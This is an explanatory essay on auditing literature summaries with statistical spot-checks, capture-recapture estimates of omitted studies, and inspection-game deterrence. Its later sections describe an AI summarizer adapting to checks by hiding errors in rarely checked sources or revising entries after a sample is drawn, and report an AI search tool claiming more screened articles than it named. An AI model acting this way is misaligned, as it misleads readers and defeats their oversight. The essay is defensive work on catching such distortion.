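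Without a source table, the reader has to sample the studies, judge whether each one supports the treatment, and decide whether the sample looks more like 70% support or 50%. Suppose the reader accepts a 5% chance of confirming a majority when exactly half of the 60 studies support the treatment, and wants an 80% chance of confirming it when 42 do. The standard approximation gives a sample of about 23 studies, and the reader would confirm the majority if at least 15 of them supported the treatment. Because the counts must be whole numbers, this rule is slightly too lenient and would wrongly confirm a majority 5.5% of the time when only half the studies support the treatment. The smallest sample that meets both targets is 26 studies, with at least 17 in support.

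For 60 studies, the source table reduces the work from about 23 checks to eight. It saves far more when the majority is narrow. The next table assumes a source list so long that removing one study hardly changes the proportions. The comparison columns give the number of clean checks needed to keep a false majority's chance of passing to at most 5%. The polling column gives the number needed to meet the same 5% limit and have an 80% chance of confirming a true majority of the claimed size.

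| Claimed share in support | Comparison, all entries | Comparison, supporting entries only | Polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| 60% | 29 | 17 | 153 |
| 55% | 59 | 32 | 617 |
| 51% | 299 | 152 | 15,455 |

When the claimed share drops from 70% to 55%, the margin falls from 40 points to 10. The comparison then takes about four times as many checks, and the poll about 17 times as many.

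The comparison and the poll give the same guarantee against a false majority, but they differ when the majority is true. The comparison always passes if every entry is accurate and the reader makes no mistakes. The poll fails to confirm a true majority one time in five, because the reader happens to draw too many unsupportive studies. For a claimed share of 70%, cutting this failure rate to one in twenty would raise the sample from 37 studies to 63. The poll's advantage is that errors in the table don't affect it, since the reader never uses the table.

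Polling also requires the reader to classify each study, which is harder than confirming an entry that already gives the outcome and the number of patients. Lindeman and Stark tell auditors to settle the rules for reading a ballot before they start, and a reader should also decide in advance what counts as support. If the reader misclassifies one study in ten at random, true support of 70% looks like 66%, and the poll needs 59 studies instead of 37.

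### Stopping early

All these figures assume that the reader chooses the sample size first and looks at the result only at the end. With a running score, the reader can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The score starts at 1. For a claimed share of 70% on a long list, each supporting study multiplies it by 1.4 and each unsupportive study multiplies it by 0.6. The reader confirms the majority when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of confirming a false majority to at most 5%. Nine supporting studies in a row would be enough.

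That will rarely happen. Rivest's approximation puts the average at about 37 studies, the same as the fixed sample in the table, but here a reader who has an unlucky start can continue until the score reaches 20 or, on a short list, until they have read everything. If the reader draws from the list of 60 without putting studies back, the factors change slightly after each draw, and eight supporting studies in a row are enough. If 42 of the 60 support the treatment, the first eight drawn will all support it about 5% of the time.

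Reading in batches makes stopping rules less efficient. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2021), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, give an example with a reported share of 75%, a 10% risk limit and rounds of 20 ballots. The sample satisfied the BRAVO rule at the 22nd ballot, but no longer did at the 40th or the 60th. Auditors who calculated the score only at the end of each round would have stopped after 80 ballots, but if they had recorded the order of the ballots, they could have stopped after 40, because the score passed the threshold during the second round. Zagórski and colleagues designed rules specifically for rounds, which need roughly half as many ballots in the first round as BRAVO applied at the end of that round. They proved that the rules respect the risk limit if the auditors set the round sizes in advance.

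Readers will find it easiest to update the score after each paper. But running an ordinary 5% test after every paper and stopping the first time it passes is a mistake, because each test is another chance to accept a false majority.

### What to do after one error

Rejecting a summary over a single error would fail many good ones. Election auditors respond to an error by enlarging the sample. How much they enlarge it depends on the direction and size of the error. An *overstatement* in this setting is a misreading that makes the winner's lead look bigger than it is, and an *understatement* makes it look smaller. (The word has a different meaning here from overstatement in a summary's conclusion.) At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark let the audit stop when

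n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

where o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements in the sample, and u₁ and u₂ are the corresponding understatements. With a 10% margin, a one-vote overstatement adds 14 ballots and a two-vote one adds 70. Understatements reduce the sample, but by less than overstatements of the same size increase it.

The penalty for two-vote errors is so high because a working machine should almost never give one candidate's vote to another. In a summary, two-vote errors are the normal kind. Moving one study from the supporting column to the other changes the count from 42–18 to 41–19, which reduces the lead by two. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, the reader of our summary could stop after 12 clean checks, but one wrong supporting entry would raise the number to 30, and a second would raise it to 47. The formula still keeps the risk within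 the limit, but it is poorly suited to a list of 60 studies.

A plan made for the list works better, as long as the reader sets it before starting. Suppose a reader checks eight supporting entries, finds one wrong, and decides to continue to 13 and accept the claim if there are no more errors. If the reader had planned from the start to make 13 checks and allow one error, a false majority would pass only 4.5% of the time. But this reader would also have accepted the claim after eight clean checks, so a false majority has a 7.5% chance of passing overall.

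Starting over after each error is riskier still. If the reader strikes out the wrong entry, runs a new 5% test on the rest and ignores the earlier checks, a table with 12 errors can have up to 12 chances to pass. At 5% each, the chance that it passes at least once could reach 46%. Gouleakis and colleagues avoid this build-up by repeating the whole test and stopping only when successes outnumber failures.

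For the 42 supporting entries, the following plan keeps the overall chance just under 5%:

1. Check nine at random, and accept the majority if all nine are right.
2. If exactly one is wrong, check five more, and accept only if all five are right.
3. If a second error turns up at any point, read the rest of the column.

Suppose two of the 42 supporting entries are wrong, which still leaves a comfortable majority of at least 40. With eight checks and no errors allowed, the summary fails 35% of the time. With the two-stage plan, the reader makes only 9 or 14 checks 91% of the time, and otherwise goes on to the rest of the column. The reader can stop once 31 supporting entries have held up, because a majority is then certain. If fewer than 31 hold up, the reader has to look for supporting studies in the other column before rejecting the claim.

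Honest errors increase the number of checks needed much more when the majority is narrow. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, gives a formula for the expected sample size when auditors know roughly how often errors occur. For a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit, the formula gives 125 ballots if one ballot in a thousand overstates the lead by one vote and another one in a thousand understates it by one vote. If 5% of ballots overstate the lead by one vote, the formula gives no answer. Errors that common could account for the entire lead, so the auditors should count every ballot.

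The same is true of a long source list with a claimed share of 55%. The majority disappears if one in 11 supporting entries (9.1%) is wrong. If the table has no errors, 32 checks of the supporting column are enough. If 5% of the supporting entries are wrong and the other column is accurate, a running score designed for that error rate takes about 250 checks on average. Confirming the majority by polling would still take far more, about 3,000 studies, because the true share would be only 52.25%.

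### Telling carelessness from skew

A reader who finds several errors can compare the error rates in the two columns to judge whether the summarizer is careless or favours one side. Wrong entries in the supporting column make support for the claim look stronger than it is, and those in the other column make it look weaker. Most sources may still support the claim in either case, but skew is a reason to distrust the parts of the summary that the reader hasn't checked.

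When most studies support a claim, careless errors make up a larger share of the non-supporting entries than of the supporting ones, because there are more supporting studies to misplace. Suppose 45 of the 60 studies really support the treatment, and a careless summarizer puts one study in ten in the wrong column, whatever it found. On average, 4.5 of the 45 supporting studies are listed as non-supporting, and 1.5 of the other 15 are listed as supporting. The resulting table has 42 supporting entries and 18 others, as in the example, but less than 4% of the supporting entries are wrong, compared with 25% of the others. Equal error rates in the two columns would therefore suggest a slight lean towards the claim, and a higher rate among the supporting entries is stronger evidence of skew than it looks.

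Showing that errors are more common among supporting entries than among the others takes many more checks than finding a single error, which took eight. In version A, 12 of the 42 supporting entries are wrong and none of the other 18 are. Suppose the reader checks 17 supporting entries and all 18 others, and finds four errors, all in the supporting column. If errors were equally common in both columns, all four would be in the supporting column 4.5% of the time, so the reader could reject equal rates at the usual 5% level. Three errors would not be enough, because all three would be there 10% of the time. In version A, 17 supporting entries include at least four wrong ones 83% of the time. Fewer than 35 checks in total cannot give even an 80% chance of success, and version A is the easiest case because every error favours the treatment.

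The number of checks needed rises steeply when some errors go the other way. Suppose that in a long list, 20% of the supporting entries and 5% of the others are wrong. Fourteen checks of the supporting column give a 95% chance of finding an error, but an 80% chance of establishing skew takes about 120 checks, half in each column. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, the same chances require 29 checks to find an error and almost 700 to establish skew. Establishing skew takes more checks because the reader needs enough wrong entries to compare two rates, rather than just one wrong entry, and most entries they check will be correct.

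A reader with a single list of 60 studies can therefore establish only severe skew, and only by reading more than half of the studies. An organisation that receives many summaries from the same person or AI tool can combine its checks. If it checks five entries from each column in every summary, it will have the 120 checks needed to tell 20% from 5% after 12 summaries, provided that the summarizer's habits stay about the same.

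## Sources left out, and why the source list cannot reveal them

In version B of the example, the source table is accurate but omits 90 studies, only 18 of which support the treatment. Including them lowers the share of studies that support the treatment from 70% (42 of 60) to 40% (60 of 150).

Checking the listed studies, whether three or all 60, cannot reveal that others were left out, because the summary describes each listed study correctly. Counting how many support the treatment doesn't help either, because 70% of the listed studies do support it, and reading more of them only makes the reader more confident in that figure.

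A long list is no safeguard either. If 60 of 150 studies support a claim, a summarizer who wanted to show majority support could list those 60 and 59 of the others. The list would cover 119 studies and still show a majority of one. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, prove a related result about researchers who test a new algorithm on many datasets and report only the best results. If the algorithm is no better than the old one and a researcher reports the most flattering third of the results, the average reported improvement stays well above zero however many results there are. The average needed for statistical significance falls as that number grows, so requiring more datasets can make it easier to claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

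### Sampling from outside the list

To catch version B, the reader needs a list of studies to sample from that did not come from the summarizer. Suppose for now that the reader has a complete list of the 150 studies. They cross off the 60 that the summarizer listed, draw 12 of the remaining 90 at random, and decide whether each one supports the treatment.

If the unlisted studies were like the listed ones, 63 of the 90 would support the treatment, and a sample of 12 would include eight or nine of those on average. In version B, it would include two or three. A reasonable rule is to flag the summary if five or fewer of the 12 support the treatment. The chance of flagging it is roughly the sum of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1−p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 5, where p is the share of unlisted studies that support the treatment. That chance is 98% when p is 0.2, as in version B, and 4% when p is 0.7. The exact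 figures, which account for drawing without replacement, are slightly better at 98.8% and 2.8%.

Leaving the listed studies out of the draw improves detection. If the reader drew 12 studies from the whole literature and kept the same threshold, they would catch version B only about two-thirds of the time, because support is 40% overall but 20% among the unlisted studies.

The alarm means that the unlisted studies don't resemble the listed ones, but "most studies" could still be true. A majority of 150 is 76, and 42 supporters are already on the list, so 34 more among the 90 unlisted studies would be enough. If 36 of the 90 supported the treatment, the claim would be true, at 52%, but the alarm would go off about two-thirds of the time. If only 33 did, the claim would be false, and the alarm would not go off 24% of the time.

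A reader who cares only about the word "most" should use a stricter threshold and accept the claim only if at least eight of the 12 support it. A false claim of a majority then passes at most 2.5% of the time. But the reader also fails to confirm the claim 26% of the time, even when the unlisted studies match the listed ones perfectly. Lowering both error rates requires a larger sample.

Komiyama and Maehara tried much the same remedy on real data. They compared two standard machine-learning methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on 66 datasets. The trees did better on average. But a researcher who reported only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could appear to show the opposite, with a result that chance alone would produce fewer than three times in 1,000. They then drew five of the 66 datasets at random, as an inspector would, and compared them with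 the reported five. In 959 of 1,000 trials, the difference was large enough to expose the selection.

They also considered discounting every report, on the assumption that the researcher had picked the best results. This requires estimating how many datasets the researcher could choose from, and it throws out many real improvements. Redrawing worked better, but their inspector started with a complete list of the datasets and could run both methods on any of them, while someone reading a summary of drug trials has no complete list of the trials.

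### Finding the unlisted studies

The reader needs to build the sampling frame through an independent search, for example by using other databases, other search terms, or the reference lists of recent papers. The search doesn't have to be complete. If it found only 30 of the 90 unlisted studies, and those 30 were a random selection, drawing 12 of them would work as well as drawing 12 of the 90.

The test does depend on whether the search favours one side. In version B, the summarizer listed 70% of the supporting studies and 20% of the others. Suppose the reader's search finds studies at the same rates, perhaps because favourable trials appear in better-known journals. Among the unlisted studies, it would find about 13 supporting studies and 14 others. The 12-study test would then raise the alarm only 42% of the time.

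Two independent searches also allow an estimate of how many studies both have missed. The method is *capture–recapture*, which biologists devised to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply it to literature searches. If search A finds N_A papers, search B finds N_B, and N_AB papers appear in both, then B has found a share N_AB/N_A of A's papers. Assuming that B found the same share of all the papers there are, the total is

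N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB

In version B, the summarizer's list can serve as search A. If the reader's search finds 100 studies and 40 of them are on the list of 60, it has found two-thirds of the listed studies. The estimated total is 60 × 100 / 40 = 150. The two searches together found 120 different studies, so about 30 are still missing. Webster and Kemp give a more careful formula for the number missing, (N_A − N_AB + 1)(N_B − N_AB + 1)/N_AB, which comes to 32 here with a standard deviation of 11. Even with that imprecision, the summarizer's 60 studies are clearly only part of the literature.

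In one of their real examples, two people screened just over 8,000 search results for a review of endometriosis. One found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 papers on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about four missed papers. This is reassuring about their screening, but the estimate doesn't cover papers that the original search never returned, since neither person could have found them. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, compared two methods that are less likely to miss the same articles: an electronic search of the Medline database and a hand search of a single journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. The two searches found 150 and 123 articles, with 115 in common, from which Webster and Kemp estimate that about three were missing.

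The formula assumes that every paper is equally easy to find. Webster and Kemp warn that if some papers are hard for both searchers to find, both will overestimate how complete their searches are. The reader whose search has the same bias as the summarizer's would find 60 studies, about 33 of them on the list, and would estimate the literature at 109 studies when it has 150.

The choice of statistical model also matters. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers estimated the number of missing references in two ways, getting 82 or 127 for one review and 140 or 188 for the other. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* describes a smaller review of trauma care, with 40 articles, for which the estimate was three missing articles, with a 95% confidence interval of zero to six. Readers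 can use estimates like these to judge whether a list is nearly complete or far from complete, but not much more.

Another way to test a search is to see whether it finds papers that the searcher already knows. A team mapping research on marine ecosystems compiled a list of 30 important articles. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* reports that their final search found 25 of them in Web of Science and 29 after they added Scopus and Google Scholar, which they described as 96.7% comprehensive. That figure is probably too high, because they had revised the search terms to find those articles, and articles that specialists can name from memory are likely to be easy to find.

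Choosing the test papers at random avoids this. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for large document collections in which reviewers read at random until they have found, say, ten relevant documents. They then start a normal search from scratch and stop only when it has found all ten again. This procedure takes a lot of reading if relevant documents are rare, and in collections for systematic reviews the share of relevant documents ranges from below 1% to 35%.

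### What AI search tools leave out

Omissions can be large and follow a pattern even when nobody wants a particular answer. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured omissions against a known set of articles. An earlier review had collected 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a term for a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. In July and August 2026, the researchers gave five AI tools the same instruction to find as many of these articles as possible.

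The coding agent Codex found 42 articles, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, the coding agent Claude Code 15, and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57, and all five missed the other 45. Every article they named was real, so a reader checking the lists for invented references would have found nothing wrong. Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so nobody can check the other 19.

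The missing articles were not a random selection:

| Articles | In the known set | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| From 2020 or later | 27 | 21 (78%) |
| From 1995 to 2019 | 71 | 34 (48%) |
| In American Meteorological Society journals | 11 | 10 (91%) |
| In the journal *Weather* | 35 | 13 (37%) |
| In *Weather*, before 2005 | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| In other journals, before 2005 | 11 | 7 (64%) |

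Sources were often left out because the search could not reach their text. The publisher Wiley offers the older *Weather* articles only as scanned images, so a search for a phrase in the text cannot find them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex could access the same website and found eight. Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar.

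Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran the two coding agents again with a university library login. Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. The login opened subscriptions and also got the agents into some websites that had blocked them, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Claude Code still missed more of the older articles, finding 93% of those from 2020 onward but only 39% of those from before 2000.

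The test covered one topic, with one run per tool, and it was hard because 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing, whereas a drug trial usually names the drug in its title. But the tools also missed plainly relevant articles. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss the plume in some depth.

A checker who looks for missing studies with the same tools tends to miss the same ones. For example, Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research found 42 and 40 articles, and all five tools together found 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. From that overlap, capture–recapture would estimate the whole literature at 67 articles or fewer, with at most ten still to find, but at least 45 were missing. Both tools ran on the same underlying model, but a different model would have met the same paywalls and scanned pages. A checker does better to search in a different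 way, such as logging in through a library, searching publishers' own websites, or looking separately for older work.

Gaps by date and publisher distort a count only if the findings also differ by date or publisher. Suppose that 50 of our 150 studies are recent and 60% of those support the treatment, while only 30% of the 100 older ones do. Overall support is 40%. If a search found recent and older studies at the five tools' combined rates, 78% and 48%, support among the studies it found would be 43%, close to the true figure. Claude Code without a login favored recent articles much more strongly, finding 33% of those from 2020 onward and 6% of those from before 2000. At those rates, and if all the older studies dated from before 2000, support would appear to be 52%, an unintended false majority.

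### When leaving studies out is legitimate

Every reviewer leaves some sources out. Suppose the summarizer in our example included only randomised trials with at least 100 patients, and 60 of the 150 studies qualify. A sample of the unlisted studies would still suggest distortion, even though the summarizer applied a sensible rule consistently. The summary's wording would be at fault, because the evidence supports a claim about large randomised trials, not about "most studies".

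A cherry-picker can usually produce a sensible-sounding rule too. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) describes cherry-picking in data as basing a claim on conditions that "may seem natural" but are crucial for getting that result rather than its opposite. One possible check is to change the conditions slightly. If the majority holds with a minimum of 80 or 150 patients, the choice of 100 hardly matters. If it appears only at 100, the reader should ask why the summarizer chose that number.

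A stated rule also makes omissions much easier to check, because the reader no longer has to guess what a fair list would include. Leaving out a study that meets the rule is an error, and the chance of finding one can be calculated the same way as for misreported sources. If 18 of the 90 unlisted studies meet the rule, a reader who checks 12 at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one. Some reviewers also list the studies they excluded and give reasons. That list is worth checking too, but it comes from the same summarizer, who may have left studies off both lists.

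None of this shows when the summarizer chose the inclusion rule. Someone who has already seen the results can try several rules and keep the one that gives the answer they like best. Komiyama and Maehara work out the simplest case for datasets, where each of N independent results has a chance α of looking significant by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1−α)ᴺ. By the same formula, if 20 candidate rules each have a 5% chance of producing a false majority, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Real inclusion rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be well above the 5% chance for a summarizer who commits to one rule before seeing the results.

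Medical reviewers often commit to a rule for choosing sources by publishing a protocol before they start. Someone using an AI tool can write the rule into the prompt and keep a dated copy. The date is weaker evidence if the summarizer already knew the literature and could predict which rule would give the desired answer. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar view about counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to change for an AI model to decide their case differently. There are usually many such explanations to choose from, and even with a good deal of transparency, a hand-picked one can look just like an ordinary one. Being able to reproduce the stated procedure doesn't prove that anyone followed it, or that they didn't discard other options. The paper therefore recommends setting rules in advance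 as well as checking afterwards.

### Software that looks for cherry-picking

Several research groups have tried to automate the search for one-sided claims, and the database tools work best when the full data are available. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* (Lin, Youngmann and colleagues, 2022) scores a general statement by splitting the data into subgroups and measuring how many agree with it, with more weight for larger groups. One of its examples is Bernie Sanders's remark in March 2020 that he had won among "people of color" in California. This was true overall, but he had lost to Joe Biden among African Americans by 20 points. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar tool for trends over time, which scores how well all the data support a trend drawn from selected points.

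A tool like this could show from a source table that the 70% majority comes entirely from trials in severe disease, which would help with version C. It would not flag version B, because the 90 missing studies aren't in the table.

Work on news avoids this limitation by comparing an article with other outlets' coverage. In *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024) collected articles about the same event, trained models to judge which statements were important, and then looked for important statements that an article had left out. The best model had an F1 score of 0.89 for judging importance (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A smaller model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.87 when it saw 100 words of another outlet's report along with the statement.

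Judging importance is only one step, and there is less evidence that the whole system detects cherry-picking. Jaradat and colleagues ran it on 2,453 events and compared the average number of omissions per outlet with two published ratings of media bias. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was significant at the 5% level. This is a rough test because the ratings also cover other kinds of bias, such as loaded wording.

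Fact-checking systems of the same period did worse. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2024) describes a system that came third in a competition to check real-world claims against web documents. Its prototypes scored close to zero on one of the four possible verdicts, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". Fewer than 7% of the training examples carried that label, so the models had little to learn from.

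More recent systems are designed specifically to detect omission. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) introduces OmiGraph, which links a news article to related coverage and uses a language model to infer why the article left something out. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also states the missing fact in words, so that the system can compare what different articles omit. Both start from related coverage that somebody has already collected. For cases with no such collection, *Reasoning About the Unsaid* also tests using a language model to simulate the surrounding news. The equivalent for a source list would be to ask a model which studies are missing. It might well name some that the reader could look up, but it cannot name a study it has never been exposed to.

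## When the summarizer adapts to the check

The calculations so far assume that where errors fall on the source list doesn't depend on where the reader will look. That is reasonable for a careless summarizer, but an optimizing summarizer tends to make errors where readers seldom look.

The check then becomes a two-move game. First, the checker chooses a probability of drawing each source. Then the summarizer, knowing those probabilities but not which sources will be drawn, chooses which entries to falsify.

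A summarizer can adapt to the check without anyone intending it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that an AI system has an incentive to do something when its training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not it reasons about rewards. If raters penalise errors about free papers but miss errors about paywalled ones, training can shift the summarizer's errors towards the paywalled papers.

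### Errors in the neglected sources

Suppose 20 of the 60 studies in the example are free online, and the other 40 are scanned or paywalled. The reader makes 90% of the checks on the 20 that are easy to access. The reader samples with replacement, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

If the 12 misreported sources are spread evenly, with four among the 20 easy studies and eight among the 40 hard ones, the reader's preference doesn't make errors harder to find. Each check has a 0.9 × 4/20 + 0.1 × 8/40 = 20% chance of finding an error, the same as under uniform sampling. But if all 12 are among the hard studies, the chance falls to 0.1 × 12/40 = 3%. Twelve checks then find at least one error 1 − 0.97¹² = 31% of the time, compared with 1 − 0.8¹² = 93% under uniform sampling. The reader would need 99 checks to reach 95%, compared with 14 under uniform sampling. A reader who always checked the same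 12 famous papers would find none of these errors.

Uniform sampling is weaker when some sources matter more than others. Aslam, Popa and Rivest show this in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, using a 2004 congressional race in Ohio whose 640 precincts ranged from 132 to 1,637 votes. They assumed a 1% margin and a cheat who would alter at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. With equal-sized precincts, the cheat would have needed to corrupt 16, and recounting 93 at random would have caught the fraud 92% of the time. With the real sizes, corrupting the seven largest would have been enough to change the result, and recounting 93 at random would have caught the fraud only 67% of the time.

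### Sampling in proportion to influence

The remedy is to draw sources in proportion to their *influence*. The influence of source i, written eᵢ, is the most that a false entry for that source could shift the conclusion in the summarizer's favour. The checker draws source i with probability eᵢ/E, where E is the total influence of all the sources. M is the smallest total influence that would overturn the conclusion.

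The proof takes two lines. If Q is the set of false entries, one draw hits Q with probability equal to the sum of eᵢ over Q, divided by E. That depends only on the total influence of Q, so every equally harmful set of errors has the same chance of a hit. Any set that overturns the conclusion has a total of at least M, so t draws find at least one false entry with probability at least

1 − (1 − M/E)ᵗ

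whichever sources the summarizer picks.

No other probabilities can guarantee more. Suppose the checker uses some other set, pᵢ, and consider the ratio pᵢ/eᵢ, the amount of checking per unit of influence. Averaged over all the influence on the list, this ratio is at most 1/E, because the probabilities add up to one. If it is higher than average for some sources, it must be lower for others. A summarizer who falsifies the entries with the lowest ratios, until their influence adds up to M, faces less than an M/E chance of a hit on each draw. (This ignores the rounding that comes from falsifying whole entries.)

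In a plain count, this is the earlier strategy of drawing uniformly from the supporting column. The weights matter when the conclusion counts some studies more than others. Suppose that, according to the summary, 42 trials covering 70% of all patients support the treatment. Two are large, with 10% of the patients each, and the other 40 have 1.25% each. The majority is false if misreported trials account for at least 20% of the patients. Both large trials or 16 small ones would be enough. The next table gives the chance that nine draws from the supporting column find an error.

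| Misreported trials | Every trial equally likely | In proportion to patients |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 large ones | 36% | 95% |
| 16 small ones | 99% | 95% |

Weighted sampling protects slightly less against errors in the small trials, where uniform sampling gave more protection than necessary. It may also save reading, since the same large trial can be drawn twice. In the Ohio example, getting uniform sampling back to 92% by the standard method would have meant recounting 193 precincts with about 95,000 votes, while weighted sampling reached 92% with about 92 precincts and 50,000 votes.

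Financial auditors have worked this way for decades. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report from the US National Academies, says that the accountant Kenneth Stringer began studying statistical sampling for the firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells in the late 1950s. With Frederick Stephan of Princeton, he developed what is now called *monetary-unit sampling*, in which the auditor samples dollars instead of invoices. If a company's accounts list $1 million in unpaid invoices and the auditor wants 100 checks, they add up the amounts in order and examine the invoice that contains each 10,000th dollar. A $5,000 invoice is 50 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one, and any invoice above $10,000 is certain to be selected.

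Stringer's method assumes that errors are overstatements and that no item is overstated by more than its recorded value. It can never select an item recorded at zero, because such an item contains no dollars, so auditors have to examine those items separately. Similarly, a spot-check can't select a study missing from the source list, so checkers have to look for missing studies separately.

### Misjudged influence and costly sources

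A reader has to estimate each source's influence from the summary, which the summarizer wrote. A trial listed as "small, no clear effect" looks unimportant even if it found serious harm. In the patient example, suppose the reader gives the misreported trials half the weight they deserve and the other supporting trials double. The chance that each draw finds a misreported trial falls from 2/7 to 1/11. Nine draws then find an error only 58% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 32 draws.

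Overestimating influence is safer than underestimating it. If every weight is at least as large as the true influence, the guarantee still holds, with the total of the weights in place of E. The larger total means more checks, but it leaves no underweighted places where errors could concentrate. Aslam and colleagues weight precincts by an upper limit on the fraud in each one for the same reason. They add that someone must detect fraud above that limit by other means, since the guarantee does not cover it.

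Whether a reader can safely check hard-to-obtain sources less often depends on how many errors those sources could hold. If 12 or more of the supporting studies in a plain count are hard to open, the summarizer can put all 12 errors there, and checking those studies less often lowers the probability of detection. If only six are hard to open, at least six of the errors must be among the other 36. The reader could then skip the hard studies and keep the same 95% chance of detection by making 17 draws from the rest instead of nine from the whole column. Nine draws from the whole column would include 1.3 hard studies on average, so skipping them saves time only if a hard study takes more than about seven times as long to check as an easy one.

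Aslam and colleagues give an example with three precincts of 60, 40 and 20 votes, where a cheat could shift the margin by up to 30, 20 and 10 votes respectively. The plan that gives auditors a 95% chance of catching a total shift of 30 votes with the least recounting never checks the middle precinct. A cheat who avoided the largest precinct would need to shift votes in both of the others, and the smallest is quicker to recount. Finding such plans by computer becomes impractical beyond about a dozen precincts, so Aslam and colleagues recommend weighted sampling for longer lists.

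### Fixing the summary before the draw

As in the Merced ballot audit, these guarantees fail if the summarizer can edit its table after the sample is drawn. A sample of 12 of the 60 studies in version A, drawn without replacement, includes 2.4 wrong entries on average. The summarizer would fix those and leave the other nine or ten, and the reader would find no errors in the sample. The same thing happens if the summarizer knows the sample in advance.

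Saving a copy of the table before the draw stops later edits from hiding errors, if the reader compares the studies with that copy. A reader using an AI tool can easily mistake a revised entry for the original, because asking the tool which passage supports entry 17 gives it a chance to revise that entry.

The method of selection can be public. Aslam and colleagues assume that a cheat knows each precinct's chance of a recount, perhaps because the law prescribes it, but cannot predict the dice rolls that decide which precincts are recounted. They suggest publishing the table of probabilities and a video of the rolls. A computer's random number generator is less safe than dice if someone can learn its *seed*, the starting number that determines all its output. The checker can roll dice to choose the seed once the summary is final, then publish it afterwards so that others can reproduce the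 draw.

Real inspections are often more predictable than they look. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), Rudolf Avenhaus discusses ticket inspectors in Munich, who in 1997 collected only about half of what they cost. One of his explanations is that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them.

### When a small chance of detection is enough

A check can also prevent distortions. Game theorists have studied this effect since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

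Ticket inspection is a simple example. Let the fare be f, the fine b, and the probability that a passenger is checked p. A passenger who pays loses f, and one who dodges the fare loses pb on average. The two are equal when p = f/b. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors need to check 5% of passengers for dodging to cost as much as paying.

The inspectors' incentives matter too. Checking wastes money if everyone pays, but passengers can dodge freely if nobody checks, so the only stable outcome has some checking and some dodging. Checking one more passenger costs e, and each dodger caught brings in b, so the inspectors break even when the share of dodgers is e/b. If a check costs €1 and a caught dodger brings in €60, that share is one in 60.

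For summaries, let G be the summarizer's gain from a distortion that nobody notices, L its loss if the checker finds the distortion, and D the detection probability. Distorting has an average payoff of (1−D)G − DL, and honesty has a payoff of zero. Honesty is at least as good when

D × (G + L) ≥ G

A summarizer caught distorting forfeits the gain G and also incurs the loss L, so the total penalty is G + L. Deterrence works when the detection probability multiplied by this penalty is at least G.

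Checking one of the 60 entries in version A at random finds an error 20% of the time. That is enough to deter the summarizer if the loss L is at least four times the gain G. If the probability of detection is 5%, L must be at least 19 times G, and if it is 1%, at least 99 times.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, include the cost of preparing each kind of report. This matters because inventing an entry is less work than reading the paper, and the effort saved is part of the temptation. (Their published condition has these two costs the wrong way round. Their own payoff equations give D(G + L) ≥ G plus the cost of the honest report, minus the cost of the false one.)

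A low chance of detection deters distortion best when the summarizer has a lot of future business to lose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* makes this point about AI companies that run models for clients, since a single proven case of tampering can end the client's trust. Checks are also more likely to catch someone who distorts repeatedly. With a 20% chance of detection each time, someone who distorts 12 summaries escapes entirely only 7% of the time.

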